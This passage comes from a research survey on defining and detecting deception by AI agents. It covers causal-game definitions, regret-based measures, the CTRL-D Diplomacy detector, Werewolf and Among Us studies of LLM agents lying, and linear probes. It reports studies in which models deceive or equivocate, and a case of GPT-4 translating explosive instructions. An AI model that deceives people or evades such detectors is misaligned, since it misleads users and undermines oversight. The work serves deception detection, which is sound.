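| Weak | Retreats | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the sender always defends and the receiver attacks only if it sees a retreat. Neither can do better by changing its policy alone. The sender averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points. Against the same receiver, an honest sender that retreated when weak would average 2.8. The sender's dishonesty lowers the receiver's average score from 1 to 0.9.

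### Belief, intention and deception

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. Philosophers call this acceptance, and it does not measure how sure the agent is.

Let φ be "the sender is strong". To test whether the receiver believes φ, the investigator adds a dotted arrow that shows the receiver whether φ is true. With this information, the receiver attacks weak senders but not strong ones. In the original game it never attacks, because it always sees the sender defend. This is how it would act if it knew φ was true, but not if it knew φ was false, so it believes φ, even when the sender is weak and φ is false.

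An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, meaning that it would have acted differently if the effect had been guaranteed anyway. For example, a weak sender gets 2 points by defending. If the receiver were certain not to attack, the sender would retreat instead and get 3. The sender therefore defends with the intention of preventing an attack.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give this test a general form. An agent with policy π intends an outcome, compared with an alternative policy π′, if

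E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′ with the outcome guaranteed]

and no smaller set of outcomes and situations satisfies the inequality. E[U] is the agent's average number of points. In the war game, π is "always defend", worth 2.9, and π′ is the honest policy, worth 2.8. If the receiver were certain to spare weak senders, the honest policy would be worth 3, so the inequality holds. A guarantee for strong senders would add nothing, because they defend and avoid attack under either policy. By this test, then, the sender intends to prevent an attack only when it is weak.

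The 2024 version also fixes a flaw in an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which the 2023 version draws on. For example, suppose a video service gets its best result when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. The service can't cause this, yet the earlier definition implies that it intends to keep the viewer "watching" in this way and no other. Under the 2024 definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

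In the 2023 definition, a sender deceives a receiver about φ if

1. the sender intends to bring about the receiver's decision,
2. the receiver believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. the sender does not believe φ.

All three conditions hold whenever the sender in the war game is weak. The third is weaker than the corresponding part of the definition of lying, B_i ¬φ, so it also covers bullshit. The sender always defends, whatever its strength, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its strength, even though it can see how strong it is. The definition therefore correctly finds deception but can't identify it as a lie.

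Suppose the sender learns its strength from an officer who is right 99% of the time. The officer makes a mistake, so a weak sender thinks it is strong and defends. The receiver again has a false belief. But this sender would have defended even if the receiver had been certain to hold back, because it thinks defending suits its type. It fails the first condition, so it has made an honest error.

In other cases, only the third condition keeps an honest speaker from being classed as deceptive. Ward and colleagues give the example of a tennis umpire who mistakenly calls a ball in. He intends the player to accept the call, but he believes it himself and would have called the ball out if he had known it was out.

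The same test could distinguish the two sellers who both said "oak", whom the buyer couldn't tell apart. If an investigator could rerun each sale and show the seller the laminate invoice first, the mistaken seller would change his answer and the liar wouldn't. This is possible when the seller is software, at least for whoever controls it.

### What the graph alone rules out

These calculations use every number in the game, but sometimes the arrows alone can rule out deception. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to that outcome and on to its own utility. Ward and colleagues proved this in 2024 for one agent making one decision. The result also applies to the war game if the receiver's policy is fixed, because the receiver can then be treated as part of the environment.

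In the war game, the path runs from the sender's action, through the receiver's decision, to the sender's points. The path would not exist if the receiver couldn't see the sender's action, or if the sender's points didn't depend on whether the receiver attacked. Without it, the sender could not intend to influence the receiver, whatever the probabilities and the other payoffs.

Ward and colleagues prove only that, for every graph with such a path, some choice of probabilities and payoffs makes the agent intend the outcome, so a path doesn't show that deception occurs.

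A second criterion, from *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), depends on what the receiver can observe. The paper defines deception by the sender's incentives, without reference to beliefs or intentions. If the receiver observes a fact before each of its decisions, no sender has an incentive to signal that fact to it, and so no sender has an incentive to deceive it about that fact. A designer can apply this rule without knowing anyone's payoffs. In the war game, a reliable scout who reported the sender's strength to the receiver before it decided would remove the sender's incentive to deceive it about that strength.

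### An algorithm that checks every setting

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) turned the definition into a program in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. They used the longer account of it in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, which Ward, Toni and Belardinelli wrote with Tom Everitt. For each setting of the game, meaning each combination of values of the chance variables, the program computes whether the sender intends the receiver's decision, what both agents believe and whether φ is true. It reports deception if all the conditions hold in any setting.

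Sahbane and colleagues call the program sound and complete because it checks every setting. Both guarantees assume that the definition is right and that the game matches reality. The war game has only two settings, but a game with 20 independent yes-or-no facts would have about a million. For larger games, Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of settings, which would give up completeness.

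An algorithm of this kind needs

- the causal graph and its probabilities,
- both agents' policies, or the power to rerun the agents under changed conditions,
- the agents' utilities, unless it can rerun them,
- the proposition φ, and
- at least one alternative policy for comparison.

The choice of alternative can change whether deception is detected. Suppose the only alternative in the war game were "always retreat". Even if the receiver were certain to hold back, always retreating would earn only 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 points, less than the 2.9 from always defending. The inequality would fail, so a checker based on it would miss the deception.

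Sahbane and colleagues also used their program during training, as a shield that rejects any new policy it finds deceptive. In both of their test games, agents trained without the shield learned to deceive, while agents trained with it learned the best honest policy. They compared the shield with another method, which removes the arrow from the sender's action to the receiver's decision during training. This method worked in the war game, but in the other game the agent learned nothing, because the sender could earn points only by influencing the receiver's bet.

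### Rerunning a language model

Because nobody can read a language model's utilities from its weights, Ward and colleagues added a definition of intention in 2024 that doesn't require knowing them. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes the agent's behaviour. They prove that this agrees with the utility-based definition if the agent chooses an optimal policy under every intervention and changes policy only when the new one is strictly better.

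The first example is an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. Its designers trained it on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, and it learned to run there. When experimenters put a coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although nobody could have known this from the original levels. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its route.

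Ward and colleagues then tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said "banana", but kept trying when the user said "apple". By the behavioural definition, it intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple".

These demonstrations use single exchanges and report no success rate. They test for intention, not deception. Ward and colleagues counted any change in an answer's meaning as a change of behaviour, but a language model that picks its words at random can change its answer without any intervention. A proper test would have to compare many runs with and without the guarantee.

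### Measuring the effect on the listener

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, leave out the speaker's beliefs and intentions and measure what happens to the listener. Their measure is the listener's regret:

regret = reward from acting on the earlier beliefs − reward from acting on the beliefs after the messages

The speaker counts as deceptive if regret is positive, neutral if it is zero and altruistic if it is negative. The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts this description. The reward can be the listener's practical result, the accuracy of its beliefs, or a mixture of the two. The measure can detect misleading truths and harmful omissions. It can also classify a speaker as not deceptive when a technically false statement brings the listener closer to the truth.

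In the war game, the weak sender is neutral when judged by regret but deceptive under Ward and colleagues' causal definition. Regret compares the receiver's score after seeing the sender's move with its score after no message at all. Before seeing anything, the receiver thinks the sender is 90% likely to be strong, so it would hold back. After seeing the sender defend, it still holds back. Either way it scores 0 against a weak sender, so its regret is zero. The causal definition instead compares the sender's policy with an honest one, under which the receiver would have attacked and scored 1.

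*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) measures the victim's loss in a third way, by comparing the victim's choice with that of an agent that reasons about the deceiver at a higher level and can recognize the bluff.

Under a definition based on regret, honest errors also count as deception. The seller who trusted the previous owner's papers leaves the buyer worse off, just as the liar does. Such a definition may be acceptable for a developer who wants to reduce harm to users, but it can't support an accusation of lying.

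To compare regret with human judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how deceptive speakers were in 1,500 short interactions. They report these correlations with the ratings:

| Scenario | Regret from results | Regret from beliefs | Both combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
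| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Most of the agreement comes from the listener's beliefs rather than the practical results. The combined measure's weights came from a regression, which may explain part of its lead.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, adapted the idea to conversations between language models. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

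(distance of the listener's final beliefs from the truth − distance of its first beliefs from the truth) / number of the speaker's messages

For a conversation about several facts, the distances are added up. Suppose the receiver in the war game takes defending as proof of strength. When the sender is weak, the receiver's probability for "strong" rises from 0.9 to 1 although the true value is 0, so the misalignment is 0.1. If the receiver instead expects every sender to defend, its probability stays at 0.9 and the misalignment is zero.

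The method needs the true facts and a second language model that estimates the listener's beliefs after each message. On 60 dialogues that people had rated, belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratings, compared with 0.74 for a measure of how far beliefs moved in any direction and 0.61 for a count of false statements. With so few dialogues, the gap between 0.79 and 0.74 is probably too small to show which measure is better.

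Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, without telling them to deceive. They report deceptive behaviour in about 26% of turns. In the house-sale task, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.20 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.67. But in the nutrition task, such training lowered the smaller Llama model's score from 0.44 to 0.13.

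The researchers then trained the smaller model with belief misalignment as a penalty. Its belief misalignment score in the house-sale task was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version, a reduction of 77.6%. Its task score was about a quarter lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53, which the researchers don't regard as a significant sacrifice. Belief misalignment was both the training penalty and the test measure, so the result doesn't show that people would find the model equally improved.

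### Sakama's causal logic

Sakama (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts*, also treats deception as a matter of cause and effect, but keeps belief as a basic operator of the logic. The theory describes how an assertion, the beliefs of speaker and hearer, and the truth of a sentence affect one another. An assertion is trustful if it is true and truthful if the speaker believes it. The seller who honestly repeats the previous owner's mistake is therefore truthful but untrustful, while a liar who happens to be right about the oak is untruthful but trustful.

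*Deception in Epistemic Causal Logic* (Sakama, 2021) extends Sakama's earlier definitions of deception to include omission and indirect deception. Its logic represents both beliefs and causes, so it can express directly that the seller's words caused the buyer's false belief, whereas in a structural causal game one has to infer that belief from her decisions. But a detector using this logic needs someone to supply the speaker's beliefs first. Ward and colleagues add that epistemic logics are hard to combine with statistical learning, and so don't suit systems that learn from data.

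The two approaches can be combined. *Thinking About Causation* (Barbero, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) adds operators to causal models for what an agent knows and for observing something new, and gives a sound and complete set of axioms. The logic isn't about deception, but the behavioural test of belief also depends on what would follow if an agent observed a particular fact.

### When behaviour fits several beliefs

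Ward, Toni and Belardinelli acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions. In the war game, for example, the receiver holds back whenever it thinks the sender is more likely to be strong than weak. Its restraint is therefore consistent with it assigning any probability from 50% to 100% to the sender being strong, and the definition treats all of these as the same belief.

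They reply that acceptance is the relevant notion for agents that have reasons to influence each other's behaviour. An investigator who wants to know more can also change the payoffs. If attacking a weak sender were worth 3 points instead of 1, the receiver would hold back only if it thought the sender was more than 75% likely to be strong. Further changes would narrow the range, provided that the receiver maximises its points.

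A harder case is an agent whose decision doesn't depend on the fact in question. By this definition, a buyer who will take the flat whatever the floor is made of has no belief about the floor, so the seller can't deceive her about it. Most people would say he could. An investigator could add a later decision to the game that does depend on the floor, such as whether she buys oil for it, but would have to anticipate that decision.

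### When the investigator has the wrong graph

An investigator's graph may also differ from the one the agent acts on. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues use a philosopher's example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. An investigator whose graph treats the uncle and the pedestrian as one person would conclude that Louis hit the pedestrian on purpose.

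Something similar may have happened with GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4, since its behaviour changed once the user already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it. Or it may have understood all along, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

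They offer a partial reply, citing a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent's behaviour can reveal the correct causal model of its environment if the agent adapts well enough to every change. But they concede it is unclear how far language models meet this condition.

The receiver of a message needs a causal model too. *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, by Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, approaches deception from the receiver's side and argues that autonomous systems should plan for the possibility that someone is feeding them false information. A phishing message, for example, can create a false sense of urgency.

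The objection is less serious when a company tests its own sales agent. The company designs the scenario, so it knows most of the graph, and it can rerun the agent thousands of times. A buyer dealing with another company's agent usually has only one conversation to go on, and the seller has little reason to let her repeat it under different conditions.

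## Detecting lies in Diplomacy, Werewolf and Among Us

Researchers can score a lie detector only if they know which messages were lies, and in games they can find out in several ways. In Werewolf and Among Us, each player has a secret role, so anyone reading the record afterwards knows who had a reason to deceive. In Diplomacy, players negotiate and then write orders for their armies and fleets, so researchers can compare each promise with what the player did. Players can also label their own messages as they send them.

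A player's role, later actions and labels for their own messages are imperfect evidence of what the player believed. A werewolf can say something true, a player can make a promise in good faith and then change her mind, and people can label their own messages carelessly.

Diplomacy has seven players, each in charge of a country on a map of Europe. The aim is to capture 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players exchange private messages and then reveal their orders simultaneously. They need allies to advance, but no rule forces them to keep their promises.

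In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published 17,289 messages from twelve games of Diplomacy in which players marked their own lies. The players marked 842 messages, or 4.9%, as lies. These labels come close to the definition of lying because senders know what they believe and intend.

In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used these games to train and test CTRL-D, a detector that looks for offers that are too good to be true.

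### From a message to a proposal

Suppose the player controlling Austria writes to Italy: "Move your army from Venice to Tyrolia, and I'll support it from Trieste." A supporting unit stays where it is and adds its strength to another unit's move.

CTRL-D first turns the sentence into Abstract Meaning Representation, a kind of graph that shows who does what to whom. From the graph it extracts a proposal, written in the game's notation for orders:

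- â, what the sender asks the recipient to do: A VEN - TYR (the army in Venice moves to Tyrolia).
- b̂, what the sender promises to do: A TRI S A VEN - TYR (the army in Trieste supports that move).

It then compares the proposal with two other actions. The recipient's own plan, a, is what Italy would probably have done without the message, in this case keeping its army in Venice. The sender's alternative, b, is something Austria might do instead of keeping its promise, such as attacking Venice once the army has left.

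CTRL-D uses part of Cicero, an agent that Meta trained to play Diplomacy at a human level, to estimate the value of each combination. Cicero's value function estimates each player's future reward from the board position and everyone's orders. Cicero also supplies the recipient's likely plan.

### Bait, Switch and Edge

Write u_R(x, y) for the recipient's estimated reward if the recipient does x and the sender does y, and u_S(x, y) for the sender's. Wongkamjan and colleagues define three values, named after the stages of a scam:

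- Bait = u_R(â, b̂) − u_R(a, b̂)
- Switch = u_R(â, b̂) − u_R(â, b)
- Edge = u_S(â, b) − u_S(a, b)

Here are some invented rewards for the example:

| Italy | Austria | Italy's reward | Austria's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to Tyrolia | Supports the move | 24 | 20 |
| Stays in Venice | Supports the move | 18 | 17 |
| Moves to Tyrolia | Attacks Venice | 10 | 25 |
| Stays in Venice | Attacks Venice | 17 | 16 |

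Bait is 24 − 18 = 6, Italy's gain from accepting if Austria keeps its promise. Switch is 24 − 10 = 14, Italy's loss if it accepts and Austria breaks the promise instead of keeping it. Edge is 25 − 16 = 9, Austria's gain from luring the army out of Venice if it intends to attack.

The offer is tempting to Italy but dangerous if false, and Austria would gain by lying. But the three values would be the same if Austria were sincere, because they measure only motive and opportunity. Edge partly resembles the causal tests of intention, since both depend on what the sender gains by influencing the recipient, but it shows only that Austria would have a reason to lie.

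A small neural network makes the final decision. BERT, an older language model, converts the message's text into a list of numbers. CTRL-D adds Bait, Switch and Edge to the list and passes it through three layers, which produce a score between 0 and 1. The verdict therefore depends on patterns in the training data, and no fixed rule requires all three values to be positive. The training data consisted of 344 messages, 59 of them lies, that experts had translated into logical form, and 1,500 more that were translated automatically.

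### Results on human lies

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 other messages, 80 of which were lies. They compared it with three alternatives:

- Direct question: Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, read the message, the position and the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender. It then answered "truthful" or "deceptive".
- Comparison of orders: the same model checked each predicted order against what the sender had said. The method flagged a message if at least as many orders conflicted with it as agreed.
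- Older network: Peskov and colleagues' neural network used the conversation and the players' relative power.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Comparison of orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Older network | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected logical forms | 0.960 | 0.300 |

CTRL-D's scores correspond to catching 19 lies, missing 61 and flagging one honest message. The language model that answered the direct question caught about 43 lies but also flagged 412 honest messages, a precision of 9.5%. That is barely better than the 8% expected from flagging messages at random, since 8% of the sample were lies. This result doesn't show how a larger or newer model would do.

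CTRL-D flagged only one honest message, in which Germany promised Russia not to interfere with a manoeuvre if Russia kept its Baltic fleet busy defending Sweden. Germany could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. One would expect this kind of mistake from a method that measures motive and opportunity.

The 95% precision is based on only 20 flagged messages, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 76% to 99%. The sample also had a higher share of lies than the full dataset. If CTRL-D had the same error rates on messages of which only 4.9% were lies, its precision would still be high, at about 92%.

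Wongkamjan and colleagues aimed to maximise recall, so that users would stop and think about any suspicious offer. Their detector instead rarely gives a warning but is usually right when it does. That is useful, because people soon ignore a detector that is usually wrong. But the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that a message is honest, since unflagged messages still had a 6% chance of being lies, compared with 8% for all messages in the sample.

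The comparison also leaves out a version of CTRL-D without Bait, Switch and Edge, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the game-theoretic part and how much from BERT's encoding of the text.

The second test used a Meta dataset with 40,000 games and 13 million messages from people and Cicero. These messages had no lie labels, so human reviewers checked the flagged ones by comparing the sender's promises with their final orders. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages with a precision of 0.727. The comparison of orders flagged 6.6% with a precision of 0.282. The direct question flagged 41.3%, too many for the reviewers to check.

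In 10,000 messages, CTRL-D would therefore find about 102 deceptive ones with 38 false alarms, while the reviewers' comparison of orders would find about 186 with 474 false alarms. Which is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The comparison also resembles a check of public commitments more than a test for lies, because it counts a player who changed her mind as deceptive and misses lies about anything other than the sender's own orders.

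### Lies with no logical form

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed in the first test, 41 had no logical form, because they didn't propose any moves. Most lies in Diplomacy are like this. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the 842 lies by keyword and found that only 286 used words such as "support" or "attack". The others included claims of friendship, excuses, and remarks like "I can settle for survival. Deal."

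The other 20 missed lies did have logical forms. When the researchers corrected the errors in these by hand, CTRL-D caught five more lies, raising recall to 0.300. At most 39 of the 80 lies had a logical form, counting these 20 and the 19 that CTRL-D had caught before the corrections. Even perfect translation could therefore raise recall to only about 49%, unless the classifier also caught lies from their wording alone.

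The improvement from hand correction may also be overstated, because the researchers corrected only messages they already knew were lies. More accurate translations of honest messages might have produced more high values for Bait, Switch and Edge, and therefore more false alarms.

Even messages that propose moves are hard to translate. In one lie from the dataset, Russia told Turkey, "Also I will move Ukraine to gal. Could you support me there?" The program has to work out that "gal" is Galicia, that "there" refers to it, and which Turkish unit could give the support. In another lie, Germany misstated its plans to move armies to Munich and Bohemia. CTRL-D missed this lie because of an error in the logical form, but the language model that compared orders caught it.

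CTRL-D's notation covers only orders, so it can't detect a week of false friendliness, even though that friendliness may later persuade the victim to accept a proposal. Son and colleagues' answer set programs had the same difficulty with John's remark about his family's money, because a program can check only what its notation can express.

The method also needs a value function. Cicero provides one for Diplomacy, but the buyer of a flat would have to estimate what she and the seller would gain from every combination of actions. That may be harder than translating the messages.

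### Language models that judge each other in Werewolf

A language model can judge a statement without a logical form or a value function. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents played Werewolf and rated the honesty of everything the others said.

Each game has two werewolves, four villagers, a seer and a doctor. At night, the werewolves choose a victim, the doctor protects someone, and the seer learns one player's role. During the day, the survivors debate and vote on whom to exile. The villagers' side wins if it exiles both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the other players. Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 games but don't name the model or models that played them.

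After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive. If it was, the speaker chooses one of four types: omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players record whether they think it was deceptive and give it a suspicion score s from 0 to 1. Each observer also keeps a running level of suspicion for every player:

new suspicion = 0.7 · s + 0.3 · old suspicion

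If a villager's suspicion of a player is 0.4 and the player's next statement scores 0.9, her suspicion rises to 0.75. The latest statement counts for more than all the earlier ones together.

The published figures conflict on how often the agents deceived. The abstract reports 7,320 statements, with werewolves deceptive in 31% of their turns. The table of results by role covers only 324 statements, about as many as ten games would produce. In it, werewolves marked 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive (76%), and villagers marked 107 of 150 (71%).

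Villagers have little reason to lie, so a rate of 71% suggests that the label doesn't measure lying. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admitted to hedging or cautious omissions, neither of which is a lie.

The observers did only slightly better than chance. The table of their verdicts gives these totals:

| | Speaker marked it deceptive | Speaker marked it honest |
|---|---|---|
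| Observer flagged it | 702 | 213 |
| Observer didn't flag it | 526 | 270 |

From these counts, precision is 77%, recall is 57% and accuracy is 57%. (The summary row of the same table lists 72%, 48% and 52%, which don't match the counts.) Precision is high mainly because speakers had marked 72% of these statements as deceptive. An observer that flagged every statement would have had 72% precision and 72% accuracy. The real observers flagged 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the honest ones.

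The villagers were also bad at picking out the werewolves. At the end of the games, the villagers' average suspicion was 46% for werewolves, 52% for the doctor and 54% for the seer. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner.

Agarwal and colleagues report that suspicion of werewolves rose from 52% to 62% over the rounds, while suspicion of villagers and the doctor stayed at about 45%. If so, longer games help observers identify werewolves. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the table by role, where average suspicion was highest for the doctor, at 61%.

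In the paper's table, observers flagged 57.5% of omissions, 51.4% of honest statements and 40.1% of fabrications. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that omissions tend to go unnoticed while fabrications attract attention.

One clue to lying in Werewolf is a mismatch between a player's public claims and their votes, which can be spotted without judging how honest the player sounds. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes models that noticed such mismatches. A simple program could also check for them if the claims were first translated into a form it can read.

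### Vague answers in Among Us

In Among Us, impostors secretly kill crewmates, who are trying to finish a set of tasks. When someone finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the surviving players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor, and impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-only games with four to eight players. Llama 3.2, a model family from 2024, played every role. Google's Gemini then labelled the messages from the meetings as one of three types of deception:

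- Falsification: "I was in Medbay the whole time", from an impostor who had just killed someone in Electrical.
- Concealment: "I finished my tasks quickly", from a player who leaves out that a killing took place nearby.
- Equivocation: "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened."

Milkowski and Weninger report that 91.2% of deceptive messages were equivocation, 2.2% falsification and 0.7% concealment. The remaining 6% were incomplete or impossible to classify. They conclude that the agents preferred vagueness to outright lies, perhaps because safety training penalises false statements more than evasive ones.

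The labels make this conclusion uncertain. The published list has no category for an honest message, so a crewmate who truthfully says she didn't see much could be labeled as equivocating. The study also doesn't report what share of all messages were lies. Gemini's labels matched human labels 86% of the time on a sample of 50 messages, but this doesn't address the missing category if the people had to choose from the same list.

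The study also sorted the same messages by purpose. About 98% were directives such as "Let's all check Electrical next", and statements of fact made up only 1.7% of impostors' messages and 0.5% of crewmates'. If these labels are right, the definition of lying applies to very few of the messages, because a lie has to state something. But Gemini was much less consistent on this task, giving the same label in all three runs for only 41% of the messages.

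The study records only ejections and wins, not agents' ratings of individual messages, so it can't show how often the other agents noticed a lie. Crews that ejected more players were more likely to win, but none of the three types of deception predicted the winner. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections (correlation 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion. A simpler explanation is that longer games have both more ejections and more messages of every kind.

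### Deception that the labels miss

*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a dataset that labels players' roles separately from their statements, so that the many true statements impostors make are not counted as lies. For Among Us, a language model labelled whether each public statement was false given what the player knew. The researchers kept only the statements that the model labelled the same way twice.

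Crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers had to instruct a model to produce all 1,616 examples of lying crewmates. These examples are useful because a detector that has only learned to recognise impostors will miss them. But the dataset leaves out statements that mislead without asserting anything false, so it can't be used to test detectors on them.

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) controls for the situation in which the agents speak. Six models continue the same saved Werewolf conversation from the same seat, either as a villager, as a wolf asked to speak like a villager, or as a wolf trying to avoid suspicion. Any consistent difference between the answers must come from the instructions. But a wolf's answer isn't necessarily a lie, since the wolf may say exactly what a villager would.

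Players may also act suspiciously on purpose. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester, and the villagers lose if they exile him. Their instructions warn that anyone who seems too suspicious may be the Jester trying to provoke them. As in *WOLF*, the speaker and the other players both assess each statement, but a high suspicion score is no longer a reliable sign of a werewolf.

Labels for text miss deception by action. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us in Minecraft, where agents see their surroundings and move about. Two of the researchers identified 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour in the records of 48 games. Eleven were non-verbal, such as pretending to carry out a task or walking away from a body without reporting it.

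A language model then labelled 192 more matches, agreeing with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. Impostor wins correlated most strongly with killing when no witness was near (0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41), while inventing an alibi had a correlation of about zero. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of these behaviours may simply be good play. An impostor who runs away from a body is avoiding detection whether or not he is trying to create a false belief.

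### Does deception improve faster than detection?

Agarwal and colleagues hypothesized that language models' ability to deceive grows faster than their ability to detect deception. *WOLF* doesn't test this, because it doesn't compare weaker models with stronger ones.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*. They ran 2,054 games with 18 models and gave each model two Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. One is based on its results as an impostor, the other on its results as a crewmate. An impostor with rating R_i should beat crewmates with average rating R_c with probability

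1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400))

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher ratings as impostors than the other models. As crewmates, smaller and non-reasoning models did about as well as they did.

More recently, Ahn and colleagues did not find this pattern when they compared 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 1,152 matches. Models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71.

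Neither study measures detection directly, because crewmates can win without catching anyone. Crewmates won 105 of Ahn and colleagues' 192 earlier matches, but only seven of those wins came from voting out the impostors. The other 98 came from finishing tasks. A model's high win rate as a crewmate may therefore reflect skill at tasks rather than at spotting liars.

Such ratings are also relative. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) makes this objection to another Werewolf benchmark, which compares language models only with each other. If every model improved equally at lying, the ratings would stay the same.

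Votes measure detection more directly. In the Werewolf games in *SocialGym* (2026), when GPT-5-mini played on the villagers' side, 77% of its votes were for a living werewolf, compared with 39% expected by chance. For GPT-4o, an older model, the figures were 76% and 41%. Both did far better than chance, but the newer model had almost no advantage over the older one. Some of these votes came from the seer, who may have known a werewolf's role without detecting any lie.

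Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, removed another source of variation by showing every model the same messages. They collected 1,224 accusations from 200 Werewolf games and tested 40 versions of openly available models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Each model took the position of a player on the villagers' side, rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (certainly a villager) to +3 (certainly a wolf), and then reported how the accusation changed its view.

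Before the accusation, models with up to 4 billion parameters rated real wolves an average of 0.80 points higher than real villagers. For models above 10 billion, the gap was about 1.3, so larger models were better at identifying wolves from the history of the game.

The models behaved like the credulous listener in dynamic epistemic logic. An accusation from a trusted villager raised their suspicion of the accused by 0.94 points, and one from a trusted wolf raised it by 0.96. Larger models were no better at resisting a trusted wolf, whose accusations raised suspicion by 0.72 points in the smallest models and 1.00 in those with at least 30 billion parameters.

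Larger models made better use of distrust. When they already rated the accusing wolf as suspicious, their suspicion rating for the accused fell slightly, by 0.12 points, whereas in the smallest models it rose by 0.30. Yang and colleagues reminded each model of its earlier rating, which may have made it less likely to change that rating. They also didn't test any leading commercial models.

Outside games, *Caught in the Act* (2025) found that larger models were better at both deceiving and detecting deception. A classifier judged 66.5% of the arguments from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to be deceptive, and 79.2% of those from a version with 14 billion. GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate at judging such arguments than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Its advantage shrank when reasoning models had written the arguments, as one would expect if better deceivers are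 harder for even a good judge to catch.

These results show that larger models are often better at both deceiving and detecting, but not which ability improves faster. To find out, researchers could collect lies from older and newer models and have models from both generations judge them, with every judge set to the same false-alarm rate. If the newer judges caught a smaller share of the newer models' lies than the older judges caught of the older models' lies, deception would have improved faster. Yang and colleagues' fixed set of messages provides half of this design, because it varies the judge but not the speaker.

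## Reading a language model's internal states for signs of lying

The agents in these games judged each other by messages, votes and moves. When the speaker is a language model, whoever runs it can also record the calculations that produced each word. Suppose the seller's agent has read the laminate invoice and writes "the floor is solid oak". If the model still represents the floor as laminate while it writes, its calculations may differ from those of a model that read only the previous owner's papers. The recorded calculations could then provide evidence of the speaker's beliefs that the messages alone can't.

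Researchers usually look for this evidence with a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as its input.

### How a linear probe works

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations. Building and using a probe takes five steps:

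1. Choose a layer, run the model on many texts and record the activations h of their tokens.
2. Label each text as honest or deceptive.
3. Fit a list of weights w, one for each activation, and a constant b, so that deceptive texts score high and honest ones score low.
4. Score a new message by averaging the scores of its tokens.
5. Flag the message if its score exceeds a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of honest messages exceed.

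The usual choice for the third step is logistic regression, which Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, write as

P(deceptive | h) = σ(w·h + b)

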